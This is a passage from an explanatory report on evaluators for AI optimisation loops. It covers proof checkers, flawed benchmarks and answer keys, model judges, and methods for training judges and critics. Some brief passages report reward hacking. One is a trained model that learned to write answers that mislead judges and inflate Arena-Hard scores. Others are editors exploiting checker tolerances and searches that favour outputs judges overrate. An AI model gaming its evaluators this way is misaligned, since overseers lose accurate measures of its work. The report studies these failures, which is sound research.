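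The curve of Gao and colleagues suggests stopping early. In their experiments, a penalty for moving too far from the original model had the same effect as stopping sooner, and it didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance. The human scores in the essay experiment also suggest that the loop should have stopped one round earlier. It is hard to know when to stop, because the evaluator's rating keeps rising after true quality has peaked. The rule of Aouad and colleagues requires the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and a KL divergence. The first has no clear equivalent for a general-purpose model, and text loops don't normally measure the second. In practice, people or programs outside the loop have to check quality occasionally to find the peak. Stopping early may also give up real improvements if the evaluator is reliable.

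## Where reliable evaluators exist and where they are scarce

How easy it is to check a loop's results depends on the task. Lee and colleagues designed their method for artifacts that are easier to judge than to construct. For some tasks judging is much easier than producing, but for others it is almost as hard, or even harder.

### The gap between judging and producing

Circle packing has one of the widest gaps between how hard it is to find a good solution and how hard it is to check one. The task is to fit a fixed number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included it in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, the study that put frozen judges into GEPA and two program-improving systems. A few lines of code can check an arrangement. In a square with sides of length 1, a circle of radius r fits if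 both coordinates of its centre lie between r and 1 − r. Two circles don't overlap if the distance between their centres is at least the sum of their radii. For 26 circles, the program checks 26 positions and 325 pairs, which takes a fraction of a second.

Computer scientists study the same gap in a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to assign true or false to each of n variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves three variables. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, but trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. The P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly find a solution to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

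Whether P equals NP is still an open question. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. AI models now find many such proofs anyway. This narrows the gap between finding and checking proofs in practice by making proofs easier to find, while checking them remains as quick and reliable as before.

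The gap is much smaller for a calculation in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. One is to work out when a stretched form of black hole starts to release information. A physicist who had already published a similar calculation needed about a day to adapt it. A colleague who receives only the final number can check the units and a few simple cases, but must repeat the calculation to check it thoroughly. Frozen judges did badly on ambiguous pronouns because they too had to solve the problem to judge the answer.

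Judging whether a research plan is worth pursuing may be as hard as writing one, or harder. A language model can write a plausible plan in a minute, but someone has to carry it out to learn what it is worth. Even then, the plan may fail because of bad luck, and nobody learns what the rejected plans would have achieved. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists share an understanding of which problems are interesting but are far from a consensus. In their experience, AI agents that propose new problems focus too much on details that a physicist might find dull. Chandra and colleagues say they can't quantify these impressions.

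### What different evaluators establish

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Main cost | Explanation it can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement is the intended one, or useful | Writing the formal proof | The step that fails |
| Exact measurement | The value of one quantity | Goals outside the measurement | Writing the measuring program | The conditions that fail |
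| Software tests | Expected behaviour on the test cases | Other cases, and faults in the tests | Writing and auditing the tests | The failed case and its output |
| Answer key | A match with the expected answer | Faults in the key or the reasoning | Expert work on each question | None |
| Simulator | A good predicted result | Differences between the model and reality | Computing time | Computed properties |
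| Expert | Approval by an informed person | The expert's own errors and tastes | Hours or days of work | Detailed reasons |
| Model judge | Approval by a model | Errors that the model repeats | Usually a few cents | Fluent reasons, which may be false |

### Proof checkers and exact measurements

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard it is to solve 3-SAT. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for the problem needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow describes the new algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity. Apart from constants and smaller factors, it needs

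2^(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so for large enough n the algorithm breaks every limit of the form 2^(cn). OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, but this is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

A pass in Lean means that the formal statement is true, but people still have to confirm that it expresses the intended claim. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the formal statement against the intended claim and found it correct. Szeider also calculated that even the version of the algorithm with the best bound does better than trying every combination only once the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, so on any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

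The theorem is still important, because many other results assumed that the hypothesis was true. But a loop whose only evaluator is a proof checker couldn't distinguish this algorithm from one that solves real problems faster, unless someone added a measurement of speed to the goal.

Checking a proof also doesn't guarantee understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student in 1985 he checked every step of an early manuscript by Johan Håstad, but couldn't explain the intuition when an adviser asked for it. After OpenAI released its refutation, two other theorists wrote simpler proofs for people to read. Lean can identify the step that fails, which is useful feedback for an editor, but it doesn't suggest a better idea.

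The main difficulty is writing a proof in enough detail for the checker. Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One step in a short, well-known proof is that a computer can efficiently combine several results using simple logical operations. The step is so obvious that Fortnow left it out of an earlier explanation of the proof, but it is very complicated to formalise. AI is making this easier. The post opens with a result that OpenAI had published without a Lean proof, but OpenAI released one before the post appeared.

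Programs that measure a quantity directly can be equally reliable, and several of the best-known search systems depend on them. Zhao and colleagues write that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve both require an automatic, objective measure of success. These two systems use language models to improve programs and have found new algorithms and mathematical constructions. The measure can be a program's running time or a test of whether a mathematical object has the required properties.

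Even these programs can have loopholes. A circle-packing checker usually allows for rounding errors, so an editor may gain a tiny amount by letting circles overlap within that tolerance. The checker also measures the total radius but doesn't show whether a better packing exists. It can, however, give precise details of a failure, such as which circles overlap. In *EvoX* (2026), a system for evolving programs and prompts, the evaluator returns both a score and further information such as logs, and the paper treats this as the standard form of evaluator for such searches.

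### Faulty software tests

Software tests are easy to run, but a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested case, or fail one despite solving the problem. Recent audits of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which models fix problems in real software, show that these faults in tests are hard to remove.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove flaws that made some of the original tasks impossible. In February 2026 it stopped using this version too. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the tasks in training, and some tests were too narrow or too wide. A narrow test rejects correct solutions because it requires a particular implementation. A wide test checks for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but by July it had audited that benchmark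 and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

Faulty tests matter more as the editor improves. Suppose that the tests for 30 of 100 tasks reject every solution, and the tests for the other 70 are sound. An editor that truly solves half the tasks in each group fails 65 tests, 15 of them with correct solutions. One that truly solves 90% of each group fails 37, 27 of them with correct solutions. The share of false failures therefore rises from 23% to 73%, although the tests haven't changed. A loop that collects feedback from failures would then mostly be trying to fix correct solutions.

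Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking should have an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a separate score on the tasks without known faults. The same information would help anyone who uses a benchmark as an evaluator in a loop, especially the hidden requirements, because an editor can't satisfy a requirement it never sees.

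### Faulty answer keys and graders

Answer keys have similar faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks. On the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They found that the model was at fault in only four cases, and that the question, the key or the grading program was faulty in the other 148.

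The physicists examined only apparent failures, so this doesn't mean that 97% of the keys were wrong. They excluded 57 of the 300 questions on these benchmarks as flawed. Most of the remaining false failures came from the grading programs. In one question about the tension T in a rope around balls of weight P, the model answered T = P/(3√6), while the key gave T = √6·P/18. The two formulas are equal, but the grader compared how they were written and gave the model no credit.

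Questions written by specialists for the purpose had faults too. The reviewers repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and other condensed matter, and excluded one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. On CritPt, its score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. The model already scored 82.6% with the original wording when the reviewers used their own solutions and grading method, so most of that increase didn't depend on changing the questions. Part of it could also come from the choice of questions, because the reviewers covered 56 of the 70.

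This kind of audit can make the corrected scores slightly too high. On four of the benchmarks, including the three based on existing exercises, it checked for correct answers marked wrong but not for wrong answers marked correct. Ansari and colleagues' main conclusion still seems sound, because there are so many false failures and examples such as the rope are easy to confirm.

Researchers have tried two imperfect ways of grading equivalent formulas. Ansari and colleagues replaced the rigid grading programs with a language model that decides whether two answers match. Chandra and colleagues avoided a model judge because it could introduce its own errors. Instead, they gave values for the quantities in each problem and asked for a number. With a ball weighing 10 newtons, for example, both formulas for the rope give 1.361. They also included values for quantities that don't affect the answer,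 to avoid giving hints. This made grading almost automatic, but two problems left conventions open and so had more than one correct number, and another was hard to convert into a numerical question.

Chandra and colleagues' experts also made mistakes in their answer keys. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the five systems tested, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the experts rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions in every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

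The costs have also reversed, and producing an answer key now costs far more than producing an answer. Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem, while a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. Checking an answer against a finished key costs almost nothing. As answers get cheaper to produce, expert work makes up a growing share of the total cost.

### Simulators, experts and model judges

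A simulator can score new artifacts without an answer key, but the score is only a prediction. Docking programs usually treat the protein as rigid and estimate binding with a simplified formula, so a molecule can score well and bind poorly. A search for the highest score also tends to favour molecules that the software overrates. To check a prediction, chemists have to make the molecule and test it in a laboratory. This is far too slow to do in each of 1,000 rounds, so in practice the simulator guides the search and chemists can test only a few of the best results.

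Experts can judge qualities that nobody has turned into a measurement, and they can explain their decisions in detail. But the errors in the physics answer keys show that even specialists make mistakes on questions with definite answers. On matters of taste, two experts can disagree about whether to accept an artifact without either being wrong, so a loop that takes its verdicts from one expert will optimise for that expert's taste. Chandra and colleagues don't measure how often physicists agree about which problems are interesting, so it remains unclear how much their tastes differ.

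Model judges are much cheaper, and they have become good at finding certain kinds of error. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) wrote a catalogue of research errors and counted how many each model found in economics papers that measure the effects of public policies. The first reasoning models, released about 18 months earlier, found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one reached 99% on papers with a single error. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90.

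These results suggest that a field can have a useful evaluator without an answer key for every paper. A list of specific errors also gives an editor something to correct. The evidence on false alarms is less complete, because Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured them with an earlier model than the one that reached 99%. A judge that called everything an error would catch every real one, so the share of its warnings that are correct matters as much as the share of errors it finds. The catalogue covers only kinds of error that researchers have already described. A paper can have none of them and still address a question of little value, so the test provides little evidence of how well a model can judge a research plan.

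### Splitting a vague goal into criteria

When a task has no strong evaluator, one option is to replace a vague question with several specific ones. Zhao and colleagues' system, MADE, does this with the yes-or-no requirements that its frozen judge checks. If v_i is 1 when the artifact meets requirement i and 0 when it doesn't, the score for k requirements is

g = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k) / k.

The judge also describes what is missing, and the editor uses this description to revise the best half of the artifacts. In a test on charts, a single attempt scored 46.2 out of 100, search with scores alone reached 54.3, and search with written feedback reached 59.9.

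A search can meet more requirements without completing more projects. On DevAI, a set of software projects, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% in the first drafts to 61.9% after three rounds of search, compared with 39.9% for the best competing system. But the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.64% to 1.82%. These figures match a drop from two projects to one out of 55, which could easily be chance.

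The scoring formula makes this result unsurprising. A project that meets nine of ten requirements scores 0.9, even if the program can't run without the tenth. Also, a program with an independent 62% chance of meeting each of seven requirements has only a 3.5% chance of meeting all seven. A loop for software would therefore need to give essential requirements more weight or treat them as conditions for acceptance.

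Splitting the goal also assumes that the list describes it well and that the judge checks each item correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested whether the judge gave consistent scores when they added noise to the charts or made the model's output more random. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, consistency was 0.93 with noisy charts and 0.90 with more random output. But they didn't compare the judge with human raters, and a judge can be consistent while repeating the same mistake. On BigGen, a set of reasoning and writing tasks, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but those scores came from the same judge that guided the search.

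A simple way to test grading criteria is to apply them to work that experts already consider good. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for physics research by AI agents, uses rubrics in which some criteria add points and others are mandatory. It also reports how the task authors' own reference papers scored on these rubrics. Many scored 100%, but one original paper scored 50%, while a report supplied with the same task scored 92%. Another paper earned full points but failed one of its three mandatory criteria. These papers may have omissions, or the rubrics may require things that good research doesn't need. In either case, an editor that optimises for the rubric could move away from work that experts accept.

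Researchers can also check an evaluator against labelled examples from a related task. Teng and colleagues tuned their judge on clothes-shopping tasks before using it for other products. They set aside some examples to choose the final version and others to measure its accuracy. This method assumes that the judge's accuracy carries over to the new products. The judge could also write comments for the editor, but the tuning rewarded only accurate scores. They examined how useful the comments were only later, through their effect on the search.

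### Saving experts for disputed cases

Another option is to let a cheap evaluator handle most cases and ask experts about the rest. Chandra and colleagues went back to their experts when a model's answer differed from the answer key. Ansari and colleagues needed physicists to review only about half of the 300 questions from the three benchmarks based on existing exercises. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro combined a human-supervised review by AI agents with separate checks by human annotators.

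In a loop, the judge could compare each pair of versions in both orders and pass the pair to an expert when the two verdicts differ. If the judge is right 80% of the time and its errors in the two orders are independent, both verdicts are right for 64% of pairs and the verdicts differ for 32%. An expert who always decides those 32% correctly raises accuracy to 96%, which is enough when one in ten of the editor's proposals is good.

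The benefit is much smaller if the judge repeats its errors. If three quarters of its errors are the same in both orders, the expert sees only 10% of pairs and overall accuracy reaches just 85%. The expert never sees the 15% of pairs that stay wrong, because the judge gives the same wrong verdict in both orders. The audits of physics benchmarks miss errors in a similar way, because nobody reviews a question if the model's answer matches a wrong answer in the key.

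Giving the expert a random sample of the pairs would expose these repeated errors. It would correct fewer verdicts directly, since the judge is right about most of the sample. But if the expert saw the judge prefer busy drawings in 20 of 100 random pairs, they could change the judge's instructions or replace it. The expert should therefore spend some time on cases where nothing seems wrong.

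## How models are trained to compare two answers

People and programs can label some comparisons correctly even in fields where they can't judge every round of an optimisation loop. Researchers use these labels to train a model to judge the rest. Better judges could improve results considerably. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled all the leaderboard attempts on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, and found at least one success for 98.9% of the tasks. A perfect judge could therefore have picked a successful attempt for almost every task.

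### From scores to reasoned verdicts

The classical judge is a reward model, which reads one answer at a time and gives it a score s. Its training uses the Bradley–Terry model, with which Duel-Evolve also ranks its candidates. The formula turns two scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.2, the model predicts a 69% chance that a person will prefer A. The training penalty is −log P(chosen answer), which is 0.37 if the person chooses A and 1.17 if they choose B. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so it is more than twice as large when the person chooses B (0.69) as when they choose A (0.31).

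Small differences between two answers can be harder to detect when a model scores each answer separately. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on a system that generates driving scenes, tested separate scoring against direct comparison on pairs of vehicle images. The model given both images at once predicted the preferred one 95% of the time, compared with 91% for separate scoring.

Many newer judges write out their reasoning before they choose. Such a judge, also called a generative reward model, reads the request and both answers, sets out criteria, often works out its own solution, and gives a verdict. It can also repeat the comparison several times and take the majority verdict. This takes more computation than producing a single number. The training labels usually cover only the verdict, so they don't show whether the reasons are true or would help an editor.

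### Labels from people and answer keys

Labels traditionally come from human preferences. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset with about 10,000 annotations, people rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) turns these ratings into preferences with a weighted sum that gives correctness the most weight and penalises verbosity. Different weights would reverse some of these preferences, so even human labels depend on someone's decision about what matters.

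People can also label specific faults. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains a judge to predict which of two replies people preferred and whether each reply leaked private information. Human labels have two main drawbacks. They are expensive, and as models improve, labels on old answers become less relevant to the answers a judge has to compare.

For verifiable tasks, an answer key can replace the human rater. A model answers a mathematics problem several times, and a program pairs an answer that matches the key with one that doesn't, labelling the first as better. These labels are easy to produce and mostly correct, but they rank a lucky answer with faulty reasoning above a careful one with a slip in the last line.

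### Answers made worse on purpose

Wang and colleagues trained a judge without human preferences or answer keys. Instead, they built pairs of answers in which one should be worse. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Meta, and 20,582 requests that people sent to a chatbot. The method has six steps.

1. Another model, Mixtral, answers the request normally. This is the better answer.
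2. Mixtral writes a similar request with a different meaning and answers that one. If the original request was to explain to a child why the sky is blue, the altered one might ask why sunsets are red. The new answer can be accurate and well written, but it is a bad answer to the original request.
3. A judge compares the two answers 15 times, writing its reasoning and a verdict each time.
4. The program picks one judgement at random from those with the correct verdict. If there are none, it drops the pair.
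5. Training teaches the original Llama model to write judgements like the ones that the program kept.
6. The new judge repeats steps 3 to 5. Every round starts again from the original Llama model, so only the training examples change.

Mixtral wrote the judgements in the first round, and the newly trained Llama judge wrote them after that. The results below are accuracies on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose between a better and a worse answer. The last column gives the results of the same procedure with HelpSteer2's human preferences.

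| Category | Before training | Constructed pairs, five rounds | Human preferences, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Hard chat | 58.9 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| Safety | 69.2 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 78.5 | 81.0 | 85.1 |
| Overall | 75.4 | 88.3 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, after which the judge reached 83.9%. Overall, training on constructed pairs worked at least as well as training on human preferences, but it worked less well for reasoning, even though Wang and colleagues had chosen requests that required reasoning. This may be because the worse answers address the wrong request, so a judge trained on them doesn't learn to find a subtle error in an argument.

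The filter in step 4 is also weak. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so at least one of 15 guesses will almost certainly be right. The program can therefore keep a judgement whose reasoning had nothing to do with its verdict.

The gains were smaller on other tests. Agreement with people's choices on MT-Bench, a set of conversations, rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. A classical reward model that other researchers had trained from the same Llama model on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, so written reasoning gave no clear advantage in accuracy on that test.

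### Judges trained by reinforcement learning

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this filter with reinforcement learning. It trained the judge on 17,000 pairs in which one answer was deliberately worse and 5,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to mathematics problems. For each pair, the judge writes several judgements, and the GRPO algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A stricter version gives 1 only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders of presentation.

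The table below compares J1 with the Llama models it started from and with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. RM-Bench contains pairs of answers with subtle errors or misleading style. PPE Correctness and JudgeBench use questions with known answers. For JudgeBench, a verdict counts here only if it is right with the two answers shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25% instead of 50%.

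| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 54.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| J1, 8 billion | 85.7 | 73.4 | 59.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 85.4 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| J1, 70 billion | 93.3 | 82.7 | 72.9 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 90.6 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 68.9 |

Training helped at both sizes, but the larger Llama model, with no training as a judge, still beat the smaller J1 on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench. When answers are either right or wrong, general ability seems to matter at least as much as training as a judge. Reinforcement learning also has only a modest advantage over older methods. EvalPlanner, a judge of the same size trained on the same pairs with a simpler method, scored 56.6% on JudgeBench and slightly higher than J1 on RewardBench.

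Training with the stricter reward can make a judge more consistent without making it more reliable. On PPE Correctness, the smaller J1 reversed 28.7% of its verdicts when the answers changed places, down from 36.8% with the other reward. The share of verdicts that were right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, but the share wrong in both orders also rose, from 24.1% to 27.4%. A loop that accepts only consistent verdicts, as Lee and colleagues' drawing loop does, would therefore get more usable verdicts, but about 62% of them would be right with either reward. On the smaller JudgeBench test, the same calculation gives an improvement from 58% to 61%.

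On PPE Correctness, 78% of the 70-billion-parameter J1's consistent verdicts were right. At that accuracy, and assuming that gains and losses are equal in size, a loop improves the text on average only if more than 22% of the editor's proposals are improvements.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that scores each answer separately, with a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. For the smaller model, training reduced ties on PPE Correctness from 25.1% to 9.4%. The trained model was right more often than the pairwise version under the both-orders rule (53.8% against 43.9%). Training may therefore remove some of the disadvantage that separate scores had in Liu and colleagues' tests of frozen judges.

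More recent rewards cover more than the final choice. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives each answer a helpfulness score and also ranks the pair. It earns 4 points for the correct ranking and loses points if its scores are far from the reference scores. It loses another half point if its scores contradict its ranking, and 8 points if its verdict is unreadable. After a while, the accuracy of its choices stopped improving, although its scores continued to improve.

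### Learning from stronger judges

A stronger model can supply labels when human labels and answer keys are too expensive, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation. The judge trained on these labels also learns the stronger model's errors, and the best available model can't be trained this way because there is no stronger model to supply the labels.

Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, used this approach to combine several kinds of expertise in one judge. They found that training a seven-billion-parameter judge only on mathematics lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 71.9% to 68.9%. Training on mathematics, code and safety together reduced such losses, but the combined judge was still worse than specialist judges in each field. Su and colleagues say this is because changes that improve one skill can undo another, and because rewarding only the verdict gives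 every word of the reasoning the same credit.

They therefore trained the three specialists first. The new judge then writes a judgement, and the specialist for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each word (strictly, each token). The training signal for a word is

log(specialist's probability) − log(new judge's probability).

If the specialist gives a word a probability of 60% and the new judge gives it 20%, the signal is +1.10, and training makes the judge more likely to produce that word. If the specialist gives the word only 5%, the signal is −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. Because each word gets its own signal, the judge gets feedback on its reasoning as well as its verdict.

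On the mathematics and code parts of JudgeBench, accuracy rose from 58.6% before training to 69.0% with ordinary mixed training and 73.1% with this method. The specialists, each tested in its own field, averaged 75.4%. The method helped little outside these fields. On ordinary chat questions from RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.0%. The specialists needed labelled pairs, so the method makes better use of existing labels but does not provide any for new kinds of task.

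### Tuning a judge's prompt for several criteria

Changing a judge's prompt takes less computation than training its weights, but different criteria can interfere with each other there too. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) adapted TextGrad to improve the prompt of a judge that scores summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. In each round, Qwen3-8B scored some summaries, and a larger Qwen model compared the scores with experts' ratings, suggested changes and rewrote the instructions. The paper measured success by rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the experts rank the summaries in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

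Tuning a separate prompt for each criterion, with a gate, raised the average correlation from 0.274 to 0.305. Attempts to tune one prompt for all four criteria mostly failed. Of all ten settings, including those with separate prompts, six never beat the starting prompt, which contained little more than an instruction to rate each quality from 1 to 5.

Darshan and Divekar identify two causes. The suggestions became vague when a single request had to cover all four criteria. Another model rated how closely each suggestion focused on one criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 to 3.7 out of 10. The editor followed the feedback closely in every setting, which rules out a failure to apply good suggestions.

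Good instructions also interfered with each other. When Darshan and Divekar combined the best instructions for the four criteria from separate runs into one prompt, the correlation fell to 0.220, below the untuned prompt's 0.284. They suspect that differences in length caused the drop, because the fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the relevance instruction still had about four.

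A repeat with stronger models casts doubt on the first cause. With DeepSeek v4, joint suggestions were almost as vague as before, at 4.25 out of 10, but every method improved the prompt. The shared prompts had correlations of 0.409 to 0.429, against 0.403 for separate prompts. A loop can therefore still improve a judge when the feedback is vague, and a strong model may benefit from seeing all the criteria together. Each result is an average of only three runs on one dataset.

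### What the benchmarks measure

Judge benchmarks differ in what counts as a better answer and how often a guess would be right. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability because it includes agreement by chance. Guessing would match the labels on about 50% of balanced pairs, so a judge that matches them on 75% is only halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

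Models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on its predecessor, RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the newer benchmark has 1,865 cases covering facts, relevance, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. In every category except ties, the judge has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 found the best answer for 75% of a balanced sample of 100 prompts. The margin of error runs from 66% to 83%, and the sample doesn't follow the official procedure, so the result only roughly indicates how well a leading model does.

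*JEV-as-a-Judge* found that judges with similar scores on this sample differed greatly in how easily style misled them. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the worse answer is the more elaborate one. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the model whose answers it rates. This raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 85.1% to 89.9%, but slightly lowered accuracy on pairs where style favours the better answer. For code, *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that changes to the order of the answers, variable names or misleading comments affected all 26 judges it tested.

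### From the benchmark to the loop

A judge that picks the best of four answers has to prefer it to three others. If those comparisons were independent, GPT-6's 75% would correspond to about 91% accuracy per pair, just enough for an editor whose proposals are good one time in ten. But the two versions compared in an optimisation loop are usually more alike than the answers in a benchmark. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and it is right 91% of the time at a certain gap in quality, it would be right 76% of the time at half that gap and 64% at a quarter of it.

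The search also favours versions that the judge overrates. *OSReward* (2026) suggests how much such selection can lower a judge's accuracy. It tests whether judges can tell if an agent has completed a task on a computer, and its hard set concentrates on failed runs that look successful. Every judge lost at least 20 points on that set. The best reached 69.7%, about what a judge would score by always answering "failed", since 70% of the runs were failures. The set was deliberately designed to target judges' weaknesses, but a long search can also end up targeting them.

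In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model that learned from a trained pairwise judge learned to write answers that mislead judges. These answers scored highly on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that also uses a model as the judge. For this reason, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns against using the same family of judges for training and the final test.

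Researchers disagree about how well benchmark scores predict a judge's usefulness. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate highly with results in later use, while Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, cite evidence that accuracy is a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results. Neither paper tests a loop that edits text. The most relevant test would take pairs of successive versions from a real loop and have people or programs label them independently.

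### Judging harder tasks

All these ways of obtaining labels become less useful as tasks get harder. People disagree or make mistakes, answer keys don't exist, and the model being judged may already be the strongest one, which leaves no stronger model to label its answers. Developers can still make an answer worse on purpose, but this teaches a judge to reject a flawed research plan, not to choose between two good ones. Training on easier problems would solve this if the judge's skill carried over to harder ones.

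Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this with MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They trained evaluators on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions from levels 4 and 5. The evaluators scored single solutions, mostly step by step, instead of comparing two.

Using the evaluator to choose among many solutions worked better than a majority vote, especially on harder problems. Using it to train a seven-billion-parameter model brought smaller gains. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9% with one training set and from 14.9% to 16.0% with another. The test has about 260 hard problems, so the model solved roughly seven more with the first set and three more with the second. With the second set, training with only the answers to easy problems had already reached 15.3%. A different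 training algorithm that also used the evaluator on hard problems lowered accuracy on them to 10.7%.

The results for code were more encouraging. An evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 programs for harder ones. This raised the share of programs that passed every test on interview problems from 3.3% to 10.7%, and the number of competition problems solved from zero to three out of 100.

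Other evidence suggests that transfer has limits. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing debate about whether models learn more from easy or hard examples, though it concerns models in general, not judges. *RubricEval* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an answer meets a given requirement. GPT-4o scored 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one, where guessing would score 50%. Larger judges aren't necessarily more accurate. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges on records of agents using software tools. Without a reference answer, six general-purpose judges of very different sizes scored 85% to 87% when assessing a small model's work on easy tasks and 69% to 73% on hard ones. Prometheus-2, an older model trained specifically as a judge, fell from 67% to 60%.

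Checking can still be easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. If a model had approved every step, the two shares would have been equal, so the models must have recognised some of their own errors. But according to *Variation in Verification* (2025), accuracy rises steadily with the checker's capability only on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, it levels off even as checkers become more capable.

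Agnihotri and Kapoor tested how well a judge can guide training. Their judge, built by the company they work for, is a model with about 26 billion parameters that gives the probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, then used it to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The judge had no access to the correct answers, but the smaller model's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with an answer key. Random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points.

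When they trained only on problems that the small model usually got wrong, it reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the key, a difference that could be due to chance. On these problems, the judge gave the answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

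## How models are trained to write feedback that improves the next draft

A judge trained on verdicts can learn to pick the better of two drafts without learning to explain how to improve either. Explanations are also harder to label than verdicts, because there are many good ways to describe a fault, and the most impressive description may not be the most useful. One option is to have people rate the explanations, as OpenAI did in 2024 to train CriticGPT, which pointed out bugs in code to help human reviewers. Instead of using these ratings, several later methods reward a critic if an editor that reads its comments writes a better draft.

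### Rewarding a critic for the revision

The methods differ in detail, but most of them repeat the same steps. Researchers in this field call a critic's explanation a critique.

1. A model writes a draft, such as a computer program.
2. The critic writes several critiques of that draft.
3. An editor, whose weights stay fixed, revises the draft once for each critique.
4. A program or a judge scores each revision, and the score becomes the reward for that critique.
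5. Training makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

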